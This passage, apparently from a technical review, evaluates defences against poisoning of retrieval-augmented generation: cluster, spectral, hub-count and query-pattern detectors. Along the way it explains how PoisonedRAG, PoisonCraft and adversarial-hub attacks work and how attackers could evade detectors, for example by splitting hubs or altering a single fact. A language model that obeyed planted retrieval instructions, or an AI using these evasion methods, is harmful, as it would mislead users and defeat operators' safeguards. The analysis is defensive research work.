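Spectral analysis treats the documents as the nodes of a graph and the similarity $w_{ij}$ of each pair as the strength of the link between them. It looks for a division of the graph that cuts as little similarity as possible. The calculation uses the Laplacian matrix $L=D-W$. $W$ contains the similarities, with zeros on the diagonal, and $D$ contains each document's total similarity to the others. For P1 the total is 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 2.84, and for H1 it is 2.18, so

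$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2.84&-0.92&-0.92&-0.50&-0.50\\-0.92&2.84&-0.92&-0.50&-0.50\\-0.92&-0.92&2.84&-0.50&-0.50\\-0.50&-0.50&-0.50&2.18&-0.68\\-0.50&-0.50&-0.50&-0.68&2.18\end{pmatrix}$$

If each document $i$ gets a number $v_i$, then

$$v^{T}Lv=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This sum is small when similar documents have similar numbers. Giving every document the same number would make the sum zero, so the method requires the numbers to add up to zero. It also divides the sum by $\sum_i v_i^2$, so that shrinking all the numbers doesn't lower the result. The smallest value possible under these conditions is $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, and the numbers that achieve it form the Fiedler vector.

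In the example, the Fiedler vector is (2, 2, 2, −3, −3). Only the six pairs of a planted and an honest document contribute to the sum, which is 6 × 0.50 × 5² = 75. Dividing by 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 30 gives $\lambda_2=2.5$. The vector (0, 0, 0, 1, −1), which separates H1 from H2, gives a higher value of 2.86. The signs in the Fiedler vector separate the planted documents from the honest ones but don't identify which group is planted. To determine that, the detector needs other information, such as the average similarity within each group (0.92 for the planted documents and 0.68 for the honest ones).

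The value of $\lambda_2$ can also serve as a score for the whole retrieved set, since a low value means the graph nearly splits into separate groups. To make sets comparable, *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scales each link by the total similarities of its two documents. The scaled $\lambda_2$ is 1.04 in the example and would be 1.25 if all five documents were equally similar to one another.

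### GuardRAG

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, built a filter that sits between the retriever and the language model and works in three stages:

1. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and drops near-duplicates. If two documents have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, only the higher-ranked one stays.
2. It clusters the rest with average linkage and a threshold specific to the question. To find the threshold, it sorts the documents' distances to their nearest neighbours and takes the middle of the largest gap. In the example these distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the threshold is 0.6. If the threshold would exceed 0.702, the filter forms no clusters. This cap is 80% of the average distance between honest documents retrieved for the same question.
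3. It scores every cluster of three or more documents and removes the one with the highest score.

With $q$ the question's vector, $\mu_i$ the mean of cluster $C_i$, $\sigma_i$ the average distance of its members from that mean, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$S_i=\cos(q,\mu_i)\cdot\log(|C_i|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon}$$

Large, compact clusters close to the question score highest. The filter has no minimum score, so it always removes a cluster if any has three members.

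Jiao and colleagues checked the premise on 900 cases, made up of 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO under each of three attacks. The attacks were the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, a white-box version that uses the retriever's parameters, and PoisonCraft, which is meant to promote a fraudulent website. In 896 cases the poisoned documents were on average closer to each other than to benign ones, and the four exceptions all came from white-box PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO. In 862 cases all the poisoned documents fell into one cluster.

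The 896 figure is less informative than it looks because, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the honest documents were also closer to each other, on average, than to the poisoned ones. A better test is to compare the distances within each group. Average distances between poisoned documents ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 across the attacks and question sets, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between honest ones, so the poisoned group was tighter.

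The filter greatly reduced attack success. The table shows results for black-box PoisonedRAG with five planted documents per question. Both systems started from the same ten retrieved documents.

| Language model | Questions | Attack success without defence | With GuardRAG | Correct answers without defence | With GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
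| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | 77% | 6% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | Natural Questions | 80% | 2% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-2-13B | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 23% | 80% |

Clustering accounts for most of the protection. With three planted documents on HotpotQA and Llama-2-13B, retrieving ten documents instead of five lowered attack success from 76% to 74%. Clustering the original five lowered it to 8%, but only 60% of answers were correct. The full pipeline lowered attack success to 3% and answered 86% of questions correctly, presumably because the extra documents replaced those the filter removed.

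The question-specific threshold also seems worth having. On MS MARCO, it removed 95% of poisoned documents and 10% of legitimate ones, while a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% and 24%.

Without an attack, the system with GuardRAG answered 90% of questions correctly, although the filter discarded 11.4% of the honest documents. Clustering discarded an average of 0.80 documents per question. Each discarded cluster has at least three members, so the filter discarded a cluster on at most 27% of clean questions. That may be tolerable for a silent filter, but if each discarded cluster raised an alert, reviewers could get about one alert for every four clean questions.

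### RAGDefender

Kim and colleagues had already built RAGDefender, a filter based on the same idea. It estimates how many retrieved passages an attacker planted and removes that many.

For questions with a single-passage answer, RAGDefender divides the retrieved passages into two clusters. It uses a standard word-frequency score to pick the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set, then counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If most passages do, its estimate $n$ of the number of planted passages is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. It finds the $n(n-1)/2$ most similar pairs and removes the $n$ passages with the highest total of squared similarities in those pairs. In the example above, $n=3$, and the three most similar pairs are exactly the pairs of planted documents.

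Questions that combine several facts need a different estimate of the number of planted passages, because their genuine passages are about different things and may not cluster well. RAGDefender counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the typical values for the set. The typical median is the median of the passages' medians, so at most half the passages can exceed it, and the count will be too low if most of the passages are planted.

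On Natural Questions, with 20 planted passages and five honest ones, RAGDefender lowered attack success against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. On average, it estimated that there were 21.4 planted passages, and it caught 94% of the planted passages. Without an attack, accuracy fell by 2% for Gemini and did not measurably change for the other models. RAGDefender was much less effective in BlendedRAG, a system that combines several search methods, where average attack success fell from 90% to 62%.

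### Group and point detectors on the same attacks

In a master's thesis at South Dakota State University, Orizu (2026) compared a group detector, which used spectral analysis of the retrieved documents' similarity graph, with a point detector, which used the local version of Mahalanobis distance. Orizu reproduced the PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with the Contriever retriever, and tried several neighbourhood sizes.

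Spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.798 on Natural Questions. It also reduced that attack's success the most, with very few false positives. Local Mahalanobis distance did best against PoisonCraft, with AUROCs of 0.879 on Natural Questions and 0.801 on HotpotQA.

The way attackers write their documents probably explains most of this. A PoisonedRAG document is embedded close to where a good answer would be, so its position is a weak signal. But the planted documents share the pasted question and the false claim. They are also likely to be each other's neighbours, in which case the local mean and covariance are partly computed from the planted documents. Xian and colleagues' detector avoided this by using a clean anchor set.

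PoisonCraft documents look nothing like normal text. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, assume an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask and wants the model to recommend a fraudulent website in an otherwise correct answer. Each document has three parts:

- an instruction to recommend the address
- words that occur often in a sample of questions
- a string of tokens that starts as a row of exclamation marks, which an algorithm then changes piece by piece to raise the document's similarity to many questions

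Such a mixture should lie further from honest documents, and measurements by Jiao and colleagues are consistent with this. On Natural Questions, the average distance from poisoned to honest documents was 0.78 for PoisonCraft and 0.72 for black-box PoisonedRAG.

Those measurements also count against this explanation, because the PoisonCraft documents were closer to each other too (0.26 against 0.38), so a group detector should have caught them easily, as GuardRAG did. The set-ups may account for the difference. Jiao and colleagues generated five PoisonCraft documents for each question, while the original attack spreads its documents over broad topics, so fewer of them may reach any one result list. They also clustered with a different embedding model from the one used for retrieval.

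Orizu also ran EcoSafeRAG on the same retrieved documents. EcoSafeRAG splits documents into sentences, selects those similar to the question, clusters the text surrounding each one, and discards surrounding text that is too alike. Orizu found that the embedding detectors had a lower false positive rate than EcoSafeRAG. Yao and colleagues found that EcoSafeRAG raised Llama 3's accuracy on clean questions by seven percentage points. Both results can be true because a filter can discard many harmless sentences and still leave enough for a correct answer.

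Orizu concludes that no detector is best for every attack and recommends combining them. This is reasonable, but an AUROC of 0.80 still means a random harmless document scores higher than a random poisoned one in a fifth of comparisons. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of harmless documents, together they flag between 5% and 10%.

For some attacks, loosely connected documents are the warning sign. Dahal and Xiong study "split-knowledge" attacks, in which each document is harmless but the combination suggests a false link. For instance, one document places Boeing's facilities in Seattle, and another describes Seattle as a hub for drug trafficking. Their detector flags retrieved sets with a low $\lambda_2$. On HotpotQA it had an AUROC of 0.932 but caught only 27% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On MuSiQue it caught 6%. Ordinary questions in MuSiQue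 combine up to four loosely related facts, so their documents also fall into separate groups, which makes them difficult for any spectral detector to distinguish from attacks.

### One planted document forms no group

An attacker who plants a single document leaves no cluster to find. GuardRAG's clustering stage ignores clusters of fewer than three documents, so it would also miss two planted documents. If an attacker planted five identical copies, the duplicate check would remove four and the clustering stage would ignore the last.

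TrustRAG, an earlier defence, has a stage that clusters retrieved passages, and this stage worked much better against five planted documents than against one. In tests by Yao and colleagues with Llama 3, it held the PoisonedRAG attack to 2% success on HotpotQA and 4% on Natural Questions when there were five planted documents. With one, the attack succeeded 46% and 48% of the time, not much below the 51% and 58% without any defence.

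Defenders can reply that limiting an attacker to one document still helps, since one document works less often than five. LTU's *RAG Security*, a project page from Lawrence Technological University, also reports that earlier single-document attacks are much less effective than coordinated ones. But it describes a newer attack, VENOM, that uses the same passage to support the false answer and discredit the correct one. *DenialRAG* (2026) presents another single-document attack and tests it against five defences, including TrustRAG. If such attacks keep improving, this reply will become much weaker.

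Yao and colleagues instead add "bait", made-up malicious texts, to the retrieved texts before clustering them, so that a lone planted document can join a cluster of bait. When a single planted document contained direct instructions to the model, bait reduced attack success from 35% to 0%. The bait imitates known tricks such as emotional blackmail and orders to ignore other text, so a false but neutrally worded refund policy would probably not resemble it.

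EcoSafeRAG also stopped single PoisonedRAG documents, reducing the attack's success rate to 0% on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. A separate rule, which discards any sentence with a similarity of at least 0.92 to the question, probably accounts for much of this result. Yao and colleagues describe the rule as highly effective by itself, which makes sense because PoisonedRAG pastes the question into its documents. A single document that answers the question without repeating it could evade both the rule and the bait.

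### Honest documents that resemble each other

Legitimate documents can form groups as tight as an attacker's, for example when dozens of newspapers print the same agency report or a company produces hundreds of pages from one template. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean documents, then added paraphrases or near-identical copies of correct passages.

| Retrieved documents | Correct answers | Honest documents removed | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed by clustering, per question |
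|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

Removing duplicates before clustering works well for exact copies, because one copy stays and its content reaches the model. It doesn't help with paraphrases, which differ enough to pass the duplicate check but are still similar enough to form a cluster. A lightly edited agency report could count as either. Templates can also cause the filter to remove pages with distinct information. Two help pages that differ only in plan name and refund window might well exceed 0.98 similarity, and the filter would then discard one of them, possibly the one that applies to the customer.

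Honest documents can also end up in the attacker's cluster. In the GuardRAG tests, one question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four honest ones named the correct answer, Lehigh County. The threshold was 0.697, just under the cap, and all nine passages formed one cluster. The filter removed them and left only an advertisement for apartments.

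The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from what it had learned in training. It could not have answered a question about a private company's refund window that way. Accuracy on questions about public facts therefore probably understates the harm from removing honest evidence.

*RAGSentinel* makes the opposite assumption about agreement between documents. It treats the majority as honest and removes the outliers, so it should work better when the honest documents resemble each other. But its guarantee requires an honest majority, and five planted documents can fill the whole top-5.

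## Watching which documents queries retrieve

Counting how often each document is retrieved across many queries reveals any that turn up for a thousand unrelated questions. A filter that compares only the documents retrieved for one question cannot detect this. Some researchers think these counts are more informative than a document's position in the embedding space. An attacker can avoid giving documents unusual positions or placing them in a tight group, but one document can change many answers only if it appears in many result lists. Making it appear less often to avoid detection also reduces the harm it does.

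Unfortunately, honest documents also differ enormously in how often they appear.

### Natural hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, explain where natural hubs come from. They define $N_k(x)$ as the number of points in a data set that have $x$ among their k nearest neighbours. Each point has k nearest neighbours, so the counts always average k, but in high dimensions a few points have much higher counts.

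An experiment showed this using 10,000 random points with coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k set to 5. In three dimensions, the counts were almost symmetric around their average, with a skewness of 0.12. The skewness rose to 1.54 in 20 dimensions and 5.45 in 100, reflecting a long tail of points with very high counts. With normally distributed coordinates, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

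The hubs are the points closest to the mean. In the earlier example of normally distributed vectors in 768 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The squared distance between two vectors averages 768 + 768 = 1,536. A vector two standard deviations closer to the mean has a squared distance of 690 from it, so its squared distance from other vectors averages 690 + 768 = 1,458. For a typical query, the squared distances to the stored vectors have a standard deviation of about 68. The central vector is therefore, on average, more than one standard deviation closer to a query than the other stored vectors are, and it will appear in many more result lists than most.

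It is still far from every query in absolute terms. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls points that become popular for this reason alone "nuisance hubs", since nothing guarantees that they are meaningfully close to their neighbours.

Real collections are less extreme. They usually vary in far fewer dimensions than their vectors have, and across 50 real data sets Radovanović and colleagues found that hubness depended more on this effective number of dimensions than on the full number. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster rather than of the whole collection. Under cosine similarity, hubs form only when the vectors favour some direction, and normally distributed data centred on the origin produced none. Text embeddings do favour a direction, and *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), a study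 of hub detection at ingestion, describes them as occupying a narrow cone.

Detectors that flag only large distances therefore miss hubs, as well as vectors that an attacker places near cluster centres. Points far from their neighbours tend to be "antihubs", which appear in few or no result lists, so these detectors mostly flag the documents that influence answers least.

### The image that matched 21,000 captions

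Attackers can build hubs far stronger than natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues added an image to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. The added image ranked first for more than 21,000 captions, while the most popular ordinary photograph ranked first for only 102. To make the hub, they changed each pixel of an arbitrary image by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 6%, which is small enough that the image could still show an advertisement.

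Pictures and their matching text tend to have low similarity scores, so a crafted image can easily outscore the correct one. In the embedding model used for this test, photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions. The crafted image averaged 0.392 across all the captions, so it typically matched a caption better than the correct photograph did.

The attack was much weaker when the queries were also images, with the crafted images ranking first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that genuine matches within one medium are closer to the query and therefore harder to outrank. Most RAG systems compare text with text, which is another reason to expect weaker hubs in them.

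Zhang and colleagues also sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built hubs that each targeted one cluster. Such a hub ranked first for every caption in its cluster, but reached the top ten for only 18% of the other captions. An existing remedy for natural hubs lowers the scores of items that match many queries in a sample. With this remedy, the rate at which general hubs ranked first fell from 85% to 0%, but the rate for cluster hubs fell only from 100% to 95%, because the targeted queries differed too much from the sample.

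### How the Adversarial Hubness Detector scores a document

In February 2026, Habler and colleagues released their open-source scanner, which looks for such hubs in an existing vector database. It runs many queries, counts how often they retrieve each item, and combines several checks into one score.

The operator can supply real user queries. Without them, the scanner uses the vectors of randomly chosen documents and the centres of clusters in the collection. The published tests used equal numbers of each. Random documents reflect what the collection contains, and cluster centres ensure that small subjects get some queries, but both may differ from what users ask. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends on a representative sample.

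The scanner scores each retrieval by multiplying a weight for the item's rank by a weight for its distance from the query. It adds up these scores for each item, so an item that often comes first gets a higher total than one that often comes twentieth.

It then measures how far each item's total $h$ lies above the median:

$$z=\frac{h-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of all items' distances from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

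The tests used 10,000 queries with 20 results each. That makes 200,000 retrievals, or an average of 40 per item in a collection of 5,000. Leaving the weights aside, suppose the median is 30 retrievals, the MAD is 15 and one chunk has 2,000. Its score is

$$z=\frac{2000-30}{1.4826\times15}=\frac{1970}{22.2}\approx 89$$

The scanner treats scores above 5 as potential threats, which here means more than about 141 retrievals.

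An ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, works less well because hubs inflate the standard deviation. If the other chunks had a standard deviation of 22, the chunk with 2,000 retrievals would score about 55. With ten such chunks, each would score only 22. A weaker hub with 300 retrievals would then score about 3 and probably be missed. Its robust z-score would be 12, because ten extreme values out of 5,000 barely change the median or the MAD.

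A second check measures whether an item's retrievals come from many subjects. The scanner sorts the queries into $m$ clusters and computes the share $p_j$ of the item's retrievals that come from each cluster $j$. The spread is the normalised entropy

$$s=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\log p_j$$

With four clusters, an item that gets a quarter of its retrievals from each has a spread of 1, while an item that gets 97% from one cluster and 1% from each of the others has a spread of 0.12. In the tests, the spread was 0.92 for hubs built for all subjects and 0.06 for hubs built for one subject.

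The stability check adds random noise to the queries and recounts how often a document is retrieved. It divides the new count by the old one and treats a high ratio as suspicious, because an ordinary document is expected to drop out of the results when the query shifts. To save time, the scanner runs this check only on the 200 items with the highest hub scores.

The evidence for the stability check is confusing. Hubs built by optimisation lost under 4% of their retrievals, while hubs built by averaging document vectors changed by up to 68%. The score rises with stability, so the less stable averaged hubs should look less suspicious, yet Habler and colleagues conclude that the check catches them. The paper gives no recall figure for these hubs.

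The scanner puts the scores from its checks on a common scale and adds them with weights of 1.0 for the hub score, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability. It gives a weight of 0.5 each to a score for hubs within a single subject and a score for items that mostly match queries in another medium, such as images retrieved by text. By default, it labels everything at or above the 99th percentile as high risk. This flags 1% of any collection, poisoned or not, so a clean store of a million chunks would produce about 10,000 high-risk labels.

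### Results on planted hubs

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in FiQA, a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items.

| Collection | Hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 | 90% |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 | 50% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 | 90% |
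| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 | 50% |
| FiQA (text) | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 | 100% |

Precision drops to 50% when a reviewer checks 20 items because there are only ten hubs to find. This is still far better than guessing, which would require opening about 500 items to find one of the ten hubs. However, the test's evidence on text comes from just five hubs.

On Food-101, with a budget of ten items, the hub score found eight of the ten hubs by itself and all ten when combined with the spread check. The full set of checks found nine, so the extra checks may have ranked a harmless item above a hub.

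A further test varied the share of the collection that was poisoned. The table gives the AUROC of the hub score.

| Collection | Up to 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FiQA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

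The decline probably occurs because the hubs displace one another from the result lists. If 10% of 5,000 items are hubs, each list has room for at most 20 of the 500, so many will rarely appear. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline, but that can't be the whole explanation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, and a new median and MAD change every score in the same way, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

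Habler and colleagues consider shares of 10% to 30% unlikely and easy to notice by simpler means, such as an alarm on the rate of new documents. This is reasonable for a large company store, but a small one might hold 200 chunks, and an attacker could reach 10% by adding about 20.

### Hubs for one subject

Habler and colleagues tested hubs built for a single subject by putting ten of them in a collection with 15 harmless items that many kinds of queries retrieve. They scanned the whole collection and reviewed the ten items with the highest scores. All ten were harmless, so recall was 0%. When they used only queries on the targeted subject, recall was 100%.

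The 0% result understates how well the whole-collection scan works. The scan's AUROC was 0.995, which means that on average 0.5% of harmless items, or about 25 in a collection of 5,000, outscored a planted hub. A reviewer who opened 50 items instead of ten would probably have found most of the hubs. The 15 harmless items may also be harder to outrank than those in a real collection, since the most popular natural image in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues came first for only 0.4% of queries.

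The 100% result may also be too optimistic, because the researchers knew which subject to scan. A defender who doesn't know must scan every subject. Food-101 has 101 categories, so reviewing ten items in each would mean opening up to 1,010 of its 5,010 items, or 20%. Scanning only the few subjects where a false answer would be dangerous is more practical, but it leaves the others unprotected.

Subject scans may add little for ordinary text collections. Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's scanner on 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science, and it found every planted hub with or without subject scans. They also searched directly for a vector that many queries on one subject would retrieve but few others would, and found none. They attribute this to text embeddings sharing a common direction, so that a vector that moves closer to one subject's queries usually moves closer to others too.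 They expect exceptions where a subject is isolated from the rest of the collection.

### A million passages without an attacker

To estimate the number of false alarms, Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on a million MS MARCO passages, which come from real web pages and included no planted hubs. The 99th percentile of the combined score was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0. Every passage scored below 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so they suggest investigating anything above 10.

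However, the scores of 13 to 17 come from the collections of about 5,000 items. A hub in MS MARCO would be ranked against 200 times as many passages, so each query would usually have a closer genuine match. The hub would probably appear in fewer result lists, and its score could be much lower.

The z-score may also behave differently at this scale. According to the paper, the audit used the same configuration as the other tests. If this included 10,000 queries with 20 results each, there were at most 200,000 retrievals for a million passages. At least 80% of the passages then had none, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. Software can avoid this by setting a minimum for the denominator. Pathak and Sharma use one divided by the number of queries as the minimum in a related score. But the size of the scores then depends on the minimum, so a threshold of 10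 no longer means the same thing in both collections.

The audit is therefore useful for judging the workload on clean data, but it provides little evidence about recall in a large store. Planting hubs among the million passages would test recall better.

### Scoring a document before it becomes searchable

A scan finds a hub only after it has entered the store. Pathak and Sharma instead compare each new document with a fixed set of test queries during ingestion. For each of $M$ queries $q_j$, the system stores $\tau_j$, the similarity of the k-th best document so far. A new document $d$ would enter that query's top-k if its similarity exceeded $\tau_j$, so its expected hub rate is

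$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system holds back the document if $h(d)$ reaches a threshold. Scoring the document and updating the stored similarities took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to ingest it, so the check slows ingestion only slightly.

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. This meant holding back any document that would enter the results of about four or more of the 5,571 test queries. The check found every hub that was optimised as a vector and effective enough to matter at the main test setting. It also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which they defined as the 1% of documents in the collection that were retrieved most often.

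The check flagged only 1.1% of glossaries and overviews, about the same rate as for random documents, even though such general pages might be expected to match many questions.

A typical natural hub would enter the results of 0.11% of the test queries, compared with 20% to 50% or more for the adversarial hubs described by Habler and colleagues. Raising the threshold would therefore let most natural hubs through and still stop the strongest attacks, but it would miss weaker ones. A high count does not prove bad intent, so Chang, Habler and Narajala, who introduced the scanner on Cisco's blog, recommend checking the content of whatever it flags.

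### Whether real attacks would look like the test hubs

The hubs in the Cisco tests were easier to detect than a real attacker's might be, because Habler and colleagues optimised vectors directly, without finding a text or image that would produce them. An attacker who can only submit documents has to find words whose embedding comes close to the ideal vector. Fewer queries will usually retrieve the resulting document than would retrieve the ideal vector, so it will get a lower score.

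Pathak and Sharma tested this with a method that replaces words piece by piece to bring a text's embedding closer to a target. The resulting texts were not fluent, but their average cosine similarity to the ideal vector was 0.86. The ingestion check still caught 91% of them on average, compared with 100% of the ideal vectors. These results are for their own check, and Cisco's scanner might do better or worse.

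The test hubs were also not designed to evade detection. An attacker who knew about the scanner could replace one strong hub with 20 weaker ones on different subjects, each retrieved by 1% of queries. In the worked example, each would have 100 retrievals and a score of (100 − 30)/22.2, or about 3.1, which is below the threshold of 5. Together they could still affect up to 20% of queries. The scanner's grouping of near-duplicates would not link them, because they cover different subjects. The detector still makes a broad attack more work, because the attacker has to write more documents.

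A document aimed at one question doesn't need such tricks. The false refund policy in Eric's test only has to appear when somebody asks about refunds, and 10,000 sampled queries may include very few such questions, so its count can be ordinary. Planting several copies doesn't change this. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, show that a few documents can fill all the results for one question while each passes a hub check.

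The argument that an attacker must give up influence to avoid detection therefore holds only for broad attacks. PoisonedRAG and most other attacks in RAG poisoning research target individual questions, and hub detection by itself is the wrong defence against them.

### Documents that appear mostly for sensitive questions

Retrieval records can also help against narrower attacks if the defender looks at which queries retrieve a document, and not only how many. Thornton proposes the query pattern differential (QPD):

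$$\mathrm{QPD}(d)=\frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+f_{\text{benign}}(d)}$$

A document's QPD is the number of times sensitive queries retrieve it divided by the number of times all queries do. A document retrieved 45 times by sensitive queries and five times by others has a QPD of 0.9. Thornton designed the measure to detect documents meant to appear only for a particular harmful request, such as how to bypass a login system. Of the four measures tested, it held up best across two very different collections.

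QPD complements a hub count because each can detect documents the other misses. If 5% of queries are sensitive and a hub appears at the same rate for every kind of query, its QPD is only 0.05. A document aimed at a single sensitive question has few retrievals but a QPD near 1.

However, QPD does not distinguish a false document from a true one on the same subject. If a company labels refund questions as sensitive, the genuine refund policy will score as high as the fake one. The measure should work best for queries that few legitimate documents should answer. For other queries, it mainly produces a list of documents to read carefully, which may still be useful if the list is short.

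Someone also has to decide which queries are sensitive, and an attack on any other subject will score low. Rarely retrieved documents can cause false alerts, because a document retrieved only once, for a sensitive query, has a QPD of 1. An operator would need to set a minimum number of retrievals before raising an alert, which delays detection of a malicious document that is retrieved only once a month.

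### Sudden spikes in retrieval

Neither a hub count nor QPD accounts for when the retrievals happened. Thornton also suggested looking for a spike in retrievals of a previously dormant document, but did not test this because it requires records from a system in long-term use.

Retrievals are not independent of one another. One user may rephrase a question several times, and a news story or tax deadline may send hundreds of people to the same page. A page that usually appears in results once a week can therefore appear 12 times in a day, which would practically never happen by chance if retrievals were independent.

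Comparing the page with others on its subject would remove many of these false alarms. If retrievals of every refund page go up together, more people are probably asking about refunds, but if only one page's retrievals go up, somebody may have changed its text or vector. Such spikes could be especially useful for finding old documents that an attacker has altered, which a check on new documents would miss.

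A newly planted document is harder to catch this way because it has no history. It could appear in results at a steady rate from its first day, as any useful new document might. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma look for result lists full of recently added documents that hardly any other queries retrieve. A legitimate upload on a new subject should appear for a variety of questions, while documents planted for one question mostly appear for that question. This method caught attacks that their checks at ingestion could not, although an attacker could wait until the documents were no longer recent or submit fake queries to make them look popular.

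Measures based on live traffic may also reveal the pattern only after users have received the false answer, a delay that a scan with sampled queries avoids. They require the operator to keep records of users' queries, which has its own drawbacks.

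## The case that embedding geometry is not enough

Position scores, group detectors and hub counts all depend on where a document's vector lies. Sceptics object that an attacker can place a document where a legitimate answer would be, and that the vector carries little information about whether the text is true. They prefer to examine a document's words, or how a language model responds to them.

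### Poisoned documents lie where good answers lie

To meet the retrieval condition, a poisoned document must be close to its target question in embedding space. The embedding model is trained to place the best legitimate documents there too. A detector that flags distant documents will therefore miss the poisoned ones, and flagging close documents instead will also flag some of the most useful documents in the collection.

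*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* illustrates this with a plot of 100 questions, the five clean documents that best match each question, and the poisoned documents. The plot reduces the vectors to the two directions in which they vary most, and the poisoned documents often appear close to their target questions.

Xian and colleagues found poisoned documents far from clean ones, but they compared them with a whole set of clean documents. The plot compares them only with the best matches for each question. A document can be as close to a question as the best clean matches and still be far from the average document, so the two findings need not conflict.

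The plot also uses a different collection, MS MARCO, with a retriever fine-tuned on it, so legitimate passages should lie much closer to the questions than the medical textbook passages did.

However, a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that embedding geometry can't reveal an attack. Documents that overlap in two directions may be far apart in the other 766. The plot also shows only the directions with the most variance, while Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to those with the least. An attacker can evade every score based on position only if the malicious documents resemble legitimate ones in all directions.

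### A changed number barely moves the vector

The easiest way to get a false document past an anomaly detector that uses only embeddings is to copy an accurate document and change one fact. An embedding mostly records what a text is about, so a refund policy with a 180-day window will usually have an embedding close to that of the same policy with a 30-day window.

Suppose the original has the vector $x$ and the altered copy has $x'$. If a detector compares both with the same reference documents, their k-th neighbour distances satisfy

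$$|s_k(x)-s_k(x')|\le\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.995, they are 0.1 apart, so their scores differ by at most 0.1. A threshold that catches the copy will probably catch the original too. Mahalanobis distance could magnify the change, but there is no obvious reason why a false number would move the vector further in a low-variance direction than a true one.

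An altered copy leaves one trace, because it forms a near-identical pair with its original. But every legitimate revision of a policy forms the same kind of pair, and an attacker who edits the original in place leaves no pair to find.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Trustworthy RAG*. Their detector combines five signals, one of which is a document's distance from the average vector of the retrieved documents. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and on 40 secure-coding rules, altering 30% of the documents in each case. The table shows recall for each kind of alteration.

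| Alteration | TruthfulQA | Secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction to override other text | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| Added false qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| Replaced names or numbers | 0% | 58% |

The 58% is less encouraging than it looks, because the published percentages correspond to catching 7 of 12 altered rules while also flagging 17 of 68 clean cases. Giri and colleagues attribute the catches to contradictions between documents, which a language model detects from the text, so the catches are little evidence that the embedding signal works.

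This evidence is indirect, because the study doesn't report how far the vectors moved or what the embedding signal detected on its own. The 0% rate also comes from only 15 altered documents, so the true rate could be as high as 20%. The result still fits the earlier one on film reviews, where position scores were close to chance when only the opinion changed.

### What the 2025 benchmark tested

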